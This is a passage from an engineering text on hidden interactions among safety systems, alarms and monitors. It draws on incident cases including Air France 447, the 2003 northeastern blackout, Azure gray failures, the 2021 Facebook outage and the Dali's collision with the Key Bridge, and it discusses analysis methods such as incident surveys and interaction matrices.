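The BEA's *Final Report* (2012) starts the sequence of events with the iced probes, followed by control inputs that destabilised the flight path. The crew then failed to connect the loss of airspeed with the right procedure and were late to recognise that they had left their flight path. The silenced warning is at most one part of this account, but it caused a dispute. The BEA withdrew a recommendation about the stall warning as "premature" before publishing an interim report. FlightGlobal reported that a pilots' union suspected the bureau of wanting to blame the crew and threatened to stop cooperating. In its final recommendations, the BEA called for a review of how the warning works at very low airspeeds, as Flying reported. It also recommended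 a dedicated visual stall warning.

A reviewer can catch this mechanism by moving the simulated condition from normal, through the alarm limit, to the worst physically possible state, with every related reading changing to match. The alarm should come on and stay on. If it stops near the worst state, a validity rule is probably rejecting readings from part of the dangerous range. One repair is to keep the alarm on until a *valid* reading clears it, though a broken sensor could then leave it sounding for the rest of the flight. Another is to tell the crew that the warning is unavailable.

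### The monitor stops and its last picture stays up

On 14 August 2003 a blackout spread from Ohio across the north-eastern United States and into Ontario. Two organisations should have seen it coming: FirstEnergy, which ran the grid around Cleveland and Akron, and the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), which oversaw the reliability of the wider region. Each had lost an important monitoring tool that afternoon, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*.

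MISO used a state estimator, which fits measurements from the grid to a mathematical model to calculate voltages and power flows. A second program uses the result to test what would overload if another line failed. The estimator normally ran every five minutes. Shortly after noon it gave a poor solution because the model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst switched off the automatic trigger while he looked for the problem. He fixed it and ran both programs successfully by hand, but forgot to switch the trigger back on before he went to lunch.

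Someone noticed more than an hour and a half later, but the estimator then failed again because another line had tripped in the meantime and its status had not reached the model automatically either. The analyst's switch had simply inhibited the estimator, but this second failure came from an unreported outage on the grid, the kind of event the estimator was supposed to assess.

FirstEnergy lost its alarms when its alarm program stalled while processing an event. New data piled up behind that event until the buffers overflowed, and the server running the program then failed. All the software automatically moved to a standby server, as designed, but the alarm program moved in its stalled state, and the standby failed 13 minutes later.

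| Time | On the grid | In the monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14:14 | | FirstEnergy's last valid alarm |
| 14:27 | Star–South Canton line trips and recloses | No alarm; a neighbouring utility phones five minutes later |
| 14:41 | | First server fails and the standby takes over |
| 14:54 | | Standby fails |
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin line trips | No alarm |
| 15:08 | | Technicians restart the first server; alarms stay frozen |
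| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper line trips | No alarm |
| 15:41 | Star–South Canton trips for good | MISO's programs produce a valid result |
| 15:42 | | An operator tells the technicians that the alarms are not working |
| 16:06 | Sammis–Star line trips and the cascade begins | |

The rest of FirstEnergy's system was still collecting good data for most of this time. Had the operators known that the alarms had failed, they could have checked the screens one by one, but the system had no alarm for that failure. Paper charts kept scrolling while their pens drew straight lines at the last recorded value, and there is no sign that anyone noticed. With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed within three seconds could take as long as 59 seconds.

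Outdated information also led the operators to reject new reports. When the neighbouring utility phoned about the line that had tripped and reclosed, the FirstEnergy operator saw no sign of the event on his own system and dismissed the report as wrong or irrelevant.

The lines failed because they touched overgrown trees, not because the alarms had failed, and the first line to fail was carrying only 44% of its rated load. NERC, which set reliability standards for the grid, rejected "the alarm processor failed" as a cause in *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) and placed the responsibility on people's decisions. This is fair but incomplete. Someone had decided to run an alarm system that could fail silently, and the technicians, whom the failing servers had paged automatically, did not tell the control room. But the alarm failure also left operators less time to act. By about 15:46 their only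 remaining remedy was to cut power to at least 1,500 megawatts of customer load around Cleveland and Akron, and even that may have been too late.

A monitor that reports only changes can easily fail unnoticed, because a failed monitor and an unchanged system both produce no reports. Displaying the age of each reading helps operators notice the failure. Watching for unnaturally smooth readings also helps, since the load on a real power line is never perfectly steady.

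### Gray failure

The technicians who restarted FirstEnergy's server ran diagnostics that showed every expected process running, including the alarm program, which was still producing nothing. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes the same pattern in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Its model has an *observer*, which gathers information about a system's health, and a *reactor*, which makes repairs based on that information. In a gray failure, at least one of the people or programs using the system finds it unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy, so the reactor makes no repairs.

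In one Azure case, virtual machines (simulated computers that customers rent) had lost most of their network connection. The failure detector relied on a heartbeat, a regular signal that a component is running. An agent on the same physical machine collected this signal locally and passed it on, so the heartbeat never used the broken connection. Repair began only after customers complained.

Redundancy can make a gray failure worse. Suppose that one of *n* core switches in a data centre silently loses packets, and that a request needs answers from *m* servers, each reached through a randomly chosen switch. The chance that the request meets the bad switch is

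1 − ((*n* − 1)/*n*)^*m*

If a request goes to 100 servers and each message takes one of 20 switches at random, the chance that the request uses any given switch is more than 99%. Routing software sends traffic around a dead switch, but it keeps using a faulty one that still answers, which is a gray failure. Adding switches helps against clean failures, but it also adds places where a gray failure can start.

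Automation can turn a gray failure into a hidden interaction, even if no automatic action caused the failure. At Azure, a storage server was short of space, but a reporting bug hid this from the manager that assigned the work. The manager kept sending data until the server crashed. The server rebooted, looked healthy and received more data. After several rounds, a failure detector classified it as beyond repair and removed it. This put more pressure on the remaining servers, which began to fail in the same way. Rebooting and removing the server were sensible responses to a crash, but the reboot did not fix the shortage and the removal made it worse.

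Huang and colleagues attribute most cloud incidents to gray failure, a judgement they base on their experience of many incidents rather than a count. Their remedies all bring the monitor's view of the system closer to the user's. A monitor can collect several signs of health instead of one heartbeat, or send test traffic that resembles real use, though heavy test traffic may burden a system that is already struggling. Huang's later system, Panorama, uses ordinary components to monitor the other components they interact with.

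Test traffic can also miss failures. The messaging company Slack switched on a security extension for its domain name, and its probes showed the name resolving correctly. Soon afterwards, users reported that their apps could not find the domain. The probes had missed that some of the name-lookup servers users relied on were returning empty answers.

### The tools run over the system that has failed

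Everyone could see that Facebook was down on 4 October 2021, but its engineers could not get the access they needed to find out why or repair it.

Facebook's data centres exchange traffic over a private backbone network. In 2021, a command meant to assess the network's spare capacity during routine maintenance disconnected the entire backbone (Facebook, 2021). An audit tool should have blocked the command, but the tool had a bug.

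Losing the backbone then triggered a protective action at the smaller sites around the world that hold Facebook's name servers, which translate its names into addresses. Each site advertises a route to its servers through the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange information about what they can reach. If a site loses contact with the data centres, it withdraws the route, on the assumption that its own connection is bad and that users are better served elsewhere. This works when one site is cut off. Without the backbone, every site was cut off and withdrew its route, so the name servers became unreachable although they still worked. The low-pressure logic at Davis-Besse had the same weakness when both channels acted at once.

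Davies, writing for RIPE Labs, reports that by 15:53:47 UTC the internet had no route left to the addresses of one of Facebook's main name servers. In *Understanding how Facebook disappeared from the Internet*, Martinho and Strickx describe the outage as seen from Cloudflare, whose public lookup service began returning errors for Facebook's name at about 15:50. They first thought their own service had broken. They could diagnose the routing problem because their equipment did not depend on Facebook's.

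Facebook's engineers could not reach the data centres over the normal network. The out-of-band network, a separate connection kept for such emergencies, was down too. Many of the tools for investigating outages also depended on the name servers. Facebook sent people to the data centres, but strict physical security slowed them down, and the machines were hard to modify even in person. The name began to resolve again at about 21:20.

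The route withdrawal may not have made the outage much worse for users, since the data centres were disconnected and users couldn't have reached them even with a correct address. The more serious criticism is that it hampered the repair, but there is little public evidence about this. Slabbert (2021), in *Better description of what happened*, a message to a network engineers' mailing list, asked how far the out-of-band network depended on the production network, and how much working name servers would have helped. Facebook did not answer either question in its account. Experts quoted in Communications of the ACM's *What Caused the Facebook Outage?* mainly blamed a network design with too little redundancy and too few fail-safes to contain the damage from a single command, rather than the audit tool's bug. Fixing that design might well have prevented this outage, but many of the repair tools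 would still have depended on the name servers.

These shared dependencies are usually in routine parts of a system, such as name lookup, login, door locks or, as at Forsmark, the power supply for the instruments. One way to find them is to check whether each tool in the emergency plan would work with the whole monitored system switched off. Facebook regularly rehearsed losing a data centre or a region, which helped it restart safely, but it had never rehearsed losing the backbone. A health rule that removes a site should also cover the case where every site fails the check at once. Leaving the routes in place is often better in that case, because a fault common to all sites probably lies elsewhere.

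### Alarm suppression hides the alarm that matters

A single fault can set off many alarms. If a pump stops, the flow drops, then the pressure, and then temperatures rise in everything the pump was cooling. Losing an electrical bus can trigger alarms on every machine it feeds. Engineers call this an alarm flood. If 60 alarms arrive within a minute and an operator needs five seconds to read each one, reading them all takes five minutes, and the important alarm may be anywhere on the list.

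Operators can miss alarms even when there are far fewer of them, if each one takes work to interpret. On the day of the 2003 blackout, MISO's alarm system registered breaker trips in FirstEnergy's area, but the operators missed them. They had to look up which line a breaker belonged to, and often had to look up something else to see why the line mattered.

Suppression is a reasonable answer. An inhibit rule hides an alarm when something the operator already knows explains it. Take an invented plant with two cooling pumps, A in service and B on standby. Low flow is only to be expected when pump A stops, so the designers write:

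*sound the low-flow alarm if the flow is low AND pump A is running*

The rule works well until the following happens:

1. Pump A trips. The alarm "pump A stopped" sounds, and the rule hides the low-flow alarm.
2. Pump B starts automatically, and within 15 seconds the flow is back to normal.
3. Pump A stays off for repair, so the rule goes on hiding the low-flow alarm.
4. Two hours later, debris blocks a strainer that both pumps feed. Pump B runs normally, but the flow falls to a third.
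5. No new alarm sounds. The panel still shows "pump A stopped", which everyone on the shift knows about.

The blocked strainer has nothing to do with pump A. The operators will learn of the blockage when the cooled machine overheats, unless another rule hides the temperature alarm for the same reason. The automatic start of pump B made the low-flow alarm rule wrong, because the state of pump A no longer explained a low flow. Two engineers could have designed the standby start and the alarm rule in different years, and each could have tested his part successfully.

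A better rule would hide the alarm only while *both* pumps are stopped and for a short time after a start, while the flow builds up. The suppression could also expire after a minute, whatever the pumps are doing. These changes bring some alarms back, and a designer who allows for every possible second fault ends up with the original flood. A common compromise is never to suppress one alarm closely tied to the harm, in this case the machine's temperature alarm.

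For each hidden alarm, it is useful to list every possible cause other than the one the suppression rule assumes. The rule is suspect if its condition can remain true after that cause no longer applies. Operators also need a list of the alarms that are currently hidden, because otherwise they cannot tell a suppressed alarm from a healthy reading.

### "No data" and "no problem"

Most alarm logic compares a reading with a limit. A missing reading is not above the limit, so no alarm sounds unless someone has planned for that case. Silence can therefore mean either that all is well or that the monitor has stopped working.

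How reassuring silence should be depends on *when* the monitor tends to fail. Let *p* be the chance that there is a problem, and *q* the chance that the monitor is dead if there is one. Suppose that a working monitor always reports a problem and never gives a false alarm. After silence, the chance of a problem is

*pq* / (*pq* + 1 − *p*)

Suppose *p* is 1%. An engineer who knows that the monitor is out of action 0.1% of the time might use that figure for *q* and calculate a combined chance of about 0.001%. But if the problem itself disables the monitor in half of all cases, *q* is 50% and the combined chance is about 0.5%, which is 500 times as high. These numbers are made up, but the error is real. An engineer can learn almost nothing from average availability about whether a monitor will work in an emergency that can disable it.

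The remedy is to give "unknown" its own state and its own response, because treating it as either "good" or "bad" can do harm. On flight 447, an invalid angle-of-attack reading stopped the stall warning, just as a safe reading would have. Facebook's sites did the opposite. They treated a loss of contact as a sign that they were unhealthy and withdrew their network routes. Similarly, when the detection circuit at Fukushima Daiichi lost power, it responded as if a pipe had broken. The right default depends on whether a missed danger or a needless action would do more harm at that moment.

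A monitor can detect missing data by timestamping each reading and raising an alarm when the newest is too old. It can also send a regular test signal along the whole path from sensor to display, which avoids the gap in Azure's heartbeat. Programs that read other programs' output also need to distinguish missing data from data that shows no problem. For example, an AI agent whose diagnostic tools return empty output can easily take it to mean that there is nothing to find. When a network link fails, though, hundreds of readings go missing together, and a separate alarm for each would create an alarm flood. One alarm for the link is enough, provided that it reaches the operators by another route.

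## Finding interactions through incident analysis

After an incident, investigators usually look first for the part that broke. That part seldom explains why the backup did not take over, or why nobody saw the trouble in time. An investigation aimed at hidden interactions therefore needs some further steps:

1. List every automatic action with its time, including any that should have happened and did not.
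2. For each fallback and each monitor, establish what state it was in when it was needed and what put it there.
3. Find the design assumption that had stopped being true.
4. Search for the same pattern elsewhere in the installation, in others like it and in old records.

The blackouts aboard the container ship *Dali* illustrate these steps. On 26 March 2024, the ship was leaving Baltimore at night when it lost electrical power twice in just over two minutes. It struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge, and six highway workers died when the bridge collapsed. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), describes what the ship's systems did almost second by second.

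### Listing the automatic actions

The *Dali*'s four diesel generators fed a 6,600-volt system. One of two transformers lowered the voltage to 440 for the steering pumps, the engine's cooling-water pumps, most of the lights and several fuel pumps. That night generators 3 and 4 were running and transformer 1 was in use.

The failure began when a signal wire in the high-voltage switchboard lost contact with its terminal. A label sleeve had kept the wire from going in fully. The wire fed an undervoltage release, a device that opens a breaker when the voltage supplied to the device drops. The release opened transformer 1's breaker, although the ship's 6,600-volt system still had power.

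| Time (a.m.) | Automatic action | Action by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1:25:00 | Transformer 1's breakers open and the 440-volt supply fails | |
| 1:25:03 | The voyage data recorder stops logging the ship's data | |
| 1:25:08 | The main engine shuts down on low cooling-water pressure | |
| 1:25:58 | Two steering pumps restart | The electrician recloses transformer 1's breakers |
| 1:26:10 | The emergency generator connects and powers the third steering pump | |
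| 1:27:04 | The power management system starts generator 2 and disconnects generators 3 and 4, which are slowing down; both main supplies fail | |
| 1:27:07 | Generator 2 restores the 6,600-volt supply | |
| 1:27:36 | | The electrician closes transformer 2's breakers and restores the 440-volt supply |
| 1:27:56 | | The third engineer restarts the fuel pump for generators 3 and 4 |
| 1:29:09 | | The ship hits the pier |

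Two expected actions are missing from the table. Transformer 2 was available at 1:25:00 but did not take over. When the 440-volt supply came back 58 seconds later, the fuel pump for generators 3 and 4 stayed off. Two minutes after that pump stopped, the generators were slowing for lack of fuel.

The exact times also show how the second blackout hampered recovery from the first. The main engine can't be restarted without its cooling-water pumps, which restart automatically 45 seconds after the 440-volt supply returns. After the first blackout, the pumps were due back at about 1:26:43, some 20 seconds before the power failed again. They were next due at about 1:28:21, 48 seconds before the collision, and the main engine never restarted.

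### What put each fallback in its state

The pump that stayed off was a flushing pump, which the builder had installed to clean out fuel pipes during maintenance. The generators also had proper supply and booster pumps, in pairs, which would have restarted automatically, but someone had to go down two levels with a flashlight to restart the flushing pump.

The crew was using a maintenance pump for this job because of an earlier change to the fuel piping. Emission limits became stricter in 2020, and the owner modified the piping so that the main engine and two of the generators could burn heavy fuel with exhaust scrubbers. The proper pumps for generators 3 and 4 could still supply them with cleaner fuels. But in January 2024 the chief engineer wrote in an email that these pumps were isolated and the generators "permanently kept" on the flushing pump's line. A technical manager at Synergy,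 the company that operated the ship, received a copy. The chief engineer later told investigators that he had worried about old fuel, and possibly biological growth, in the disused pipes. He did not have the few days needed to clean them. His successor kept the arrangement.

Synergy's managers inspected the ship twice a year, and the proper fuel pumps were on their checklist. The last four inspection reports contain no remark about them. Two of the reports include photographs of the flushing pump, and in one the pressure gauges show that it was running. An inspector looking for leaks and worn parts could easily have passed it because the pump itself worked well.

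Transformer 2 did not take over because its breaker was set to manual control. Automatic control would have restored the 440-volt supply in about 10 seconds instead of 58. The builder, the operator and the classification society (the body that certifies a ship's design) had no rule about the setting, so each crew chose for itself.

The faulty transformer breaker was in use because of another blackout the day before. In port on 25 March, a crew member closed an exhaust damper by mistake, which stalled the only generator supplying the ship. Generator 3 took over. The electrician then restored the 440-volt supply through transformer 1, whose breaker had the loose wire, although the ship had run on transformer 2 for at least seven months. He said such a changeover was common practice.

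Generator 3 then ran for about five minutes and stopped because nobody had yet restarted the flushing pump. The same fuel failure occurred the following night, but this first time the ship was docked and the failure did no harm. Asking why generator 3 had stopped, and what would happen if it stopped the same way while the ship was under way, could have exposed the interaction in time. This is a good reason to work through the four steps after small incidents too.

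The engine shutdown dated from the ship's construction, when the owner at the time asked for an engine that met the rules of Germanischer Lloyd, a classification society that required a shutdown on low cooling-water pressure. By delivery in 2015 the owner had chosen another society, whose rules did not require the shutdown but allowed it if the crew could override it. The builder kept the shutdown and added an override. If the crew pressed a button within six seconds at the station controlling the engine, which that night was the bridge, the engine would keep running at 40% of its rated speed. Six seconds may be enough to dismiss a false alarm on a quiet watch, but on the *Dali* the alarm came during a blackout, when the crew had many other things to deal with.

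The emergency generator took 70 seconds to connect, although it was required to connect within 45. It could not start until a switch confirmed that its radiator damper was open. The NTSB could not establish why that confirmation came late. In a test seven weeks later, the generator connected in time.

Investigators should also record the fallbacks that worked, because a list of failures alone doesn't show which protections are worth keeping. Generator 2, for example, was on standby and connected within three seconds of the second blackout.

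### What the recorder lost

A ship's voyage data recorder stores the sound on the bridge along with data such as speed, heading and position. On the *Dali*, an internal battery kept the bridge microphones recording through the first blackout. The unit that logged the data had no battery, and international rules did not require one. The unit was supposed to switch to the emergency generator, but the generator was not running yet. The log therefore has a gap of about 55 seconds, until the electrician restored power.

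Some of the instruments may have had backup power and kept producing data, but nothing stored it. Others, including the rudder position sensor, would have lost power anyway. This matters because the pilot asked during the gap whether the ship still had steering, and the second mate and helmsman said it did. In fact, none of the steering pumps had power and the rudder could not move.

Investigators filled part of the gap with data from the ship's automatic identification system, a radio beacon that kept broadcasting position, speed and heading. They used two alarms in the engine-room monitoring system and a sound on the bridge recording to work out when the emergency generator connected. The sound resembled a panel switching from one supply to another, and they heard something similar when they simulated a blackout in May.

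Other evidence was never recorded or was hard to extract. The recorder recorded only the bridge end of telephone calls to the engine room. It also mixed several microphones into shared channels, which made it hard to separate voices from alarms. A certified technician could not download the full 30 days of data while on board, even with the manufacturer's help, so the NTSB took the memory units to the manufacturer's American office.

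The data gap itself resulted from a hidden interaction. The blackout that investigators most needed to understand also stopped the log, and the log's fallback depended on a generator that took time to start. When reconstructing a timeline, it helps to find at least one record that does not share a power supply with the failed system, and to treat any gap in the main log as a period when anything may have happened.

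### Reproducing an intermittent fault

The loose wire took four weeks to find. Investigators and the builder's engineers began on 1 April by trying to put transformer 1 back in service, but its breaker would not close. On 10 April the breaker closed several times and then tripped during a changeover. The builder's engineers attributed the trip to a false alarm caused by the repeated tests. The examination ended without an explanation for the blackout.

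The team left transformer 1 connected to see whether the fault would recur, and two days later the 440-volt supply failed again without warning. Later in the month the engineers attached instruments and tried different electrical loads, but found nothing. On 29 April the breakers tripped once more. By then the control was set to automatic, and transformer 2 took over by itself, as it could have done on the night of the accident. The instrument readings now indicated a fault on the high-voltage side. The engineers checked that circuit wire by wire and found one loose in its terminal. With the wire properly inserted, the breaker closed.

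If the investigation had ended on 10 April, the closest thing to a finding would have been a false alarm. The only way to catch an intermittent fault may be to leave the suspect equipment running where another failure would be harmless.

### Finding the assumption that failed

Generators 3 and 4 needed fuel from the flushing pump, which needed 440-volt power from those generators. The proper fuel pumps used the same supply, but they would have restarted as soon as it returned, while the generators were still running. The ship was designed on the assumption that whichever pump fed the generators would restart by itself. That was true until a crew started relying on the flushing pump, which did not restart automatically.

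It helps to write such an assumption as a plain sentence and then find out when it stopped being true. For the engine shutdown, the sentence might be "if the cooling water fails, stopping the engine is the safer choice", which is probably right in the open sea but probably wrong a few ship lengths from a bridge. For the recorder, it might be "when the ship has no power, there is nothing to log".

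This step also helps distinguish a hidden interaction from a known and accepted risk. Everyone involved knew part of the fuel problem. The engineers knew which pump they were using, and after the accident a Synergy technical manager agreed that the pump was unacceptable as the main source of fuel because there was only one. But the company had no policy on using the pump, and nothing in the inspection reports suggests that anyone considered what would happen in a blackout at sea.

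It is harder to judge how much the fuel pump contributed to the collision. The NTSB attributes the first blackout to the loose wire, and the collision to the resulting loss of propulsion and steering close to the bridge. It lists the pump, the manual breaker setting, the engine shutdown and the emergency generator as safety concerns that did not cause the first blackout. If the power had stayed on after 1:25:58, the crew would have had nearly two and a half minutes between the return of the cooling pumps and the collision. It is uncertain whether they could have restarted the engine and turned a ship of that size in time.

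### Searching for the same pattern

A search for other cases depends on how investigators describe the pattern. After the wire was found, Synergy had an outside engineer inspect the switchboards of the *Dali* and two other ships for faulty parts, and he found the switchboards in good working order. Finding the hidden interaction elsewhere would mean looking for any machine that depends on a pump that needs a manual restart after a power failure.

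The NTSB found that at least one other Synergy ship used the flushing pump in the same way. The company managed 55 ships at the time. One of its technical managers told the crews he oversaw to stop the practice, but Synergy had not yet made this a company rule when the NTSB published its report. The board recommended that Synergy do so and check that crews complied. It also asked the *Dali*'s builder to trace other ships with the same engine and automatic shutdown, and to warn their owners.

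The same search can cover a whole industry if old incident reports are available. Murphy and colleagues at Oak Ridge National Laboratory searched the records of US nuclear plants, mostly reports that plants must send to the NRC, for events up to the end of 1983. They searched the abstracts by keyword for categories such as common-cause failures, failures of redundant equipment, sudden disturbances of the reactor, fires and floods. An event qualified if it met the NRC's definition of an adverse system interaction and involved, or could have involved, a safety system. For each one, the team recorded how it started, how it spread, who or what revealed it and what the plant did about it.

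They screened over 4,000 events, reviewed about 400 in detail and kept 204. They then used the features of those 204 to search the databases again. This second pass produced another 500 events for review, of which 31 qualified, bringing the total to 235.

The two-pass method is easy to copy because early finds supply search terms that nobody would have thought of at the start. The first pass kept about one in 20 of the events it screened, and the second kept about one in 16. A search guided by known examples should do much better than a broad one if the records still contain many similar events. The small improvement may mean that the first pass had already found most events of the known kinds, or that the keywords were too crude to identify the rest. In either case, the second pass could find only events that resembled the first 204.

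### How the interactions came to light

In 95 of the 235 cases, something had actually gone wrong and spread. The other 140 were potential events, in which someone had found the dependency before anything triggered it. The main ways of discovery differ sharply between the two groups:

| How it was discovered | Actual events (95) | Potential events (140) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abnormal behaviour during operation | 79 | 2 |
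| Routine testing | 9 | 6 |
| Special testing | 1 | 10 |
| Checking of the design | 1 | 40 |
| Notice from the reactor's supplier | 0 | 57 |

The split between the columns is partly a result of the definitions. An event counts as actual only if the interaction took place, so a dependency that a design check finds on paper almost always counts as a potential event. The first column alone is therefore not enough to conclude that analysis and testing are nearly useless.

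The result for routine testing is more robust. Routine testing revealed 15 of the 235 interactions, or about 6%, even though plants test their safety equipment constantly. Design checks revealed 41. These figures count only the interactions each method found, not the hours it took or the interactions it missed.

About half of the actual events happened while the plant was running at steady power. In about half of the actual events, equipment with no safety function had degraded a safety system, compared with a third of all 235 events. Reviewers who examine only the safety systems would miss the source of many of these events. The most common remedy was a design change (128 events), followed by a change in procedures or administration (48).

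### Interaction failures in cloud software

In *Fail through the Cracks* (EuroSys 2023), Tang, Bhandari and colleagues made a comparable study of cross-system interaction failures in cloud software, which arise from the way two systems work together. They classified 11 (20%) of 55 incidents publicly described by large cloud providers as failures of this kind. They then examined 120 cases from the bug reports of seven open-source systems that companies often run together, including Spark, Hive and Kafka.

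Of the 120 cases, 51% concerned data passing from one system to another, 32% concerned management (which includes configuration and monitoring), and 17% concerned control. Often each system followed its own rules, but the two gave different meanings to something they shared, such as a data type or a setting.

An outage of Google's login service in December 2020 shows how a hidden interaction can disable an important service. According to Google's incident report, the company was moving the login service to a new system for allotting computing resources. Parts of the old system remained in place and wrongly reported that the service was using no resources. After a grace period, the automation cut the service's allotment to match, and people could not log in to Google's products for most of an hour. Google had safety checks to stop unintended cuts, but they did not cover a reported use of zero.

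Like the Oak Ridge team, Tang and colleagues used their findings to guide a further search. They tested how Spark and Hive exchange data and found 15 more discrepancies. Because they tested running software, they could find faults that nobody had reported, whereas Murphy and colleagues searched only records.

In both studies, failures between systems are common enough to justify searching for them separately, but the rates can't be compared. The cloud study counts ordinary software failures, most of which don't disable any protection, and uses bug reports that users and developers chose to file. The nuclear survey counts only events that affected safety systems and uses reports required by law.

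### What the numbers leave out

Reporting rules affect how many events a survey can find. A search of one database returned 238 reports for 1969, 2,516 for 1975 and 3,837 for 1980, and plants wrote 5,657 reports in 1983. The number of adverse interactions that Murphy and colleagues found did not follow this rise, but peaked in 1980. The team attributes the peak to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which led to many design reviews and new requirements that revealed potential events. The fall after 1980 could therefore mean that plants had become safer, or only that people were searching less.

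Generic events also inflate the totals. If a design problem affected several plants, the survey counted it once for each plant. For instance, the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse found that a failed level instrument could let gas into certain pumps and damage them, and five plants reported this as five events. Six of the survey's 23 categories consist of generic problems, with 41 events among them. Counting each of the six once would reduce the total from 235 to 200, and other categories may also contain repeats. Counting by plant is reasonable for finding out how many plants need repair, but counting each design once is better for finding out how often designers make such mistakes.

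Hindsight affects both the surveys and the investigations they draw on. A reviewer applying the NRC's definition has to decide whether a dependency was unanticipated, already knowing that it caused trouble. Two careful reviewers could disagree, particularly if the drawings showed the connection but nobody had thought about its effect.

Hindsight can make the crew's inspection of the *Dali* look careless. Three days before the accident, they completed a six-monthly inspection of the high-voltage switchboard, which included checking for loose small parts and the condition of terminals, and recorded nothing abnormal. The builder's own engineers knew that something had opened that breaker, and they still needed four weeks and two more blackouts to find the wire. The NTSB thought that infrared imaging might have revealed it earlier, and recommended a better method of inspection.

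The largest omission from incident records is interactions that nothing has triggered yet. Suppose, for illustration, that an interaction is triggered on average once in 1,000 years of a plant's operation. If 80 plants share the design, ten years of records cover 800 plant-years, and the chance that at least one report exists is about 55%. If only one plant has the flaw, the chance is about 1%. Incident records are therefore much better at revealing flaws that many plants share than flaws unique to one, such as a pipe that one crew has rerouted.

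Incident databases can also underrepresent interactions that occur mainly in rare conditions. The survey found only four cases of induced human action, the kind seen at Three Mile Island. Murphy and colleagues warn against taking comfort from this, because such errors are most likely during severe accidents and the databases contain very few of those.

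## Searching a design before it goes into service

Incident records are of little help with a plant that hasn't been built yet, so the search has to start from the design. Changes are also easiest at that stage. Moving a pipe connection on a drawing takes some recalculation, but moving it in a finished reactor can require a long shutdown.

Specialists tend to review a plant one system at a time, and the NRC's *Task A-17 Systems Interactions in Nuclear Power Plants* (1980) notes that the regulator's reviewers divide the work in much the same way. If a smoke detector can stop a diesel engine, it may therefore be no reviewer's job to find that out. A systematic search needs a method that makes people examine combinations of systems as well as individual ones.

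### The interaction matrix

Westinghouse's search of its AP600 reactor design is a thorough example. The AP600's passive safety systems cool the reactor using gravity, natural circulation and compressed gas instead of pumps. The plant also has ordinary pumps and heaters for daily operation. NRC staff wanted to know whether running this equipment at the wrong time could interfere with the passive systems.

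Brockhoff, Corletti and colleagues (1996), in *The AP600 Adverse System Interactions Evaluation Report*, describe how Westinghouse searched:

1. List the safety functions. There were six: stopping the nuclear reaction, cooling the core, keeping the reactor's pressure boundary intact, keeping enough water in it, having somewhere for the heat to go, and keeping the containment intact.
2. List the systems that perform those functions. These are the systems that an interaction could harm.
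3. List the systems that could do the harm. Westinghouse followed the connections on the piping drawings, then added systems that serve structures such as the containment and the control room.
4. Put the second list in the columns of a grid and the third in the rows, and examine each pair.

The grid for the ordinary equipment has 19 rows and 13 columns, or 247 pairs. About a fifth of the pairs have an entry that refers to a written discussion. The team drew a second grid to compare the passive systems with one another.

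For each pair, Westinghouse looked separately for two kinds of interaction. In a *process fluid* interaction, water, steam or gas from one system affects the other. In an *actuation* interaction, a signal or a level in one system starts or stops the other. Separating them is useful because analysts find the first kind on piping drawings and the second on logic diagrams, and a pair can have both. For example, the startup feedwater pumps help by removing heat through the steam generators, but while they deliver water, they also delay the automatic start of the emergency heat exchanger. Westinghouse did not consider this delay harmful, because the exchanger still starts if the water level keeps falling.

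The emergency heat exchanger was also part of the most instructive interaction in the report. It takes hot water from the reactor, cools it and returns it, and it needs no pump because the cooled water sinks. In an earlier version of the design, the return pipe joined the reactor's pipework downstream of the main coolant pumps. Calculations for that layout showed the following:

1. The reactor loses its normal cooling, and the exchanger opens while the main pumps are still running.
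2. The pumps drive water backwards through the exchanger.
3. The pumps stop. Natural circulation should now move the water forwards, but the flow only slows down and stops.
4. The exchanger cannot remove enough heat.

The exchanger fails because the pumps are running when it opens, even though nothing in this sequence is broken. Westinghouse moved the return pipe to the suction side of the pumps, where water flows forwards through the exchanger whether or not the pumps are running.

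In the new layout, the exchanger removed more heat than before when the pumps were running, which could overcool the reactor after a large break in a steam pipe. Safety-grade equipment therefore stops the pumps automatically in an accident. Water could still flow backwards if only the two pumps in the opposite loop were running, so the designers arranged the power supplies to keep a single electrical fault from stopping both pumps on the exchanger's side.

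Another entry concerns pumps that automatically empty the sump at the bottom of the containment. After a pipe break, the water in the sump has to stay there because the emergency cooling reuses it. The pumps would send it out of the building, so the signal that seals the containment also closes their discharge line.

Another entry depends on the order of events. Ordinary pumps can inject water from the refuelling tank into the reactor, which helps while they work. If they later fail, water has to flow by gravity from a tank that is emptier than if the pumps had never started. Westinghouse calculated that the flow would still be sufficient in the worst case.

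The designers wrote the report to support their own design, and a blank cell means only that they saw no interaction there. Nobody ever built an AP600, so there is no operating experience to check those blanks against.

### A small worked example

The same grid works for much smaller systems, and for software. For example, a hypothetical data centre with nobody on site at night has to keep its servers powered, contain any fire and, when something is wrong, alert an engineer who lives 20 minutes away.

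- A battery carries the servers as soon as the grid fails, and can do so for 30 minutes.
- A diesel generator starts, takes over from the battery and recharges it.
- Load shedding then disconnects the "office" circuit so that the generator isn't overloaded. The circuit stays off until someone resets it.
- If the fire system detects smoke in the generator room, it closes the air louvres to starve the fire and sends an alarm.
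- Remote monitoring sends all alarms to the engineer through a network switch.

| What acts | Effect on the generator | Effect on the battery | Effect on the fire system | Effect on monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Battery takes over | None | – | None | Keeps it powered |
| Generator starts | – | Recharges it | Exhaust smoke may reach the detector | None |
| Load shedding | Lightens its load | None | None (it has its own battery) | Cuts off the network switch, which is on the office circuit |
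| Fire system trips | Closes its air supply | Puts the load back on it | – | Sends an alarm |

Three of the cells describe trouble, and none looks very serious on its own. The engineer can manage without the network switch for an hour if the generator is running, and a false fire alarm at least brings someone to the building. Together they can bring the data centre down:

1. The grid fails. The generator starts, and the engineer receives the message "generator running" and goes back to sleep.
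2. Load shedding disconnects the office circuit, including the network switch.
3. Smoke from the cold engine reaches the detector. The louvres close, but the alarm cannot leave the building.
4. The engine stops for lack of air, and the battery takes over again.
5. The servers stop half an hour later.

If the smoke had reached the detector before load shedding, the alarm would have gone out and the engineer could have arrived with about ten minutes to spare.

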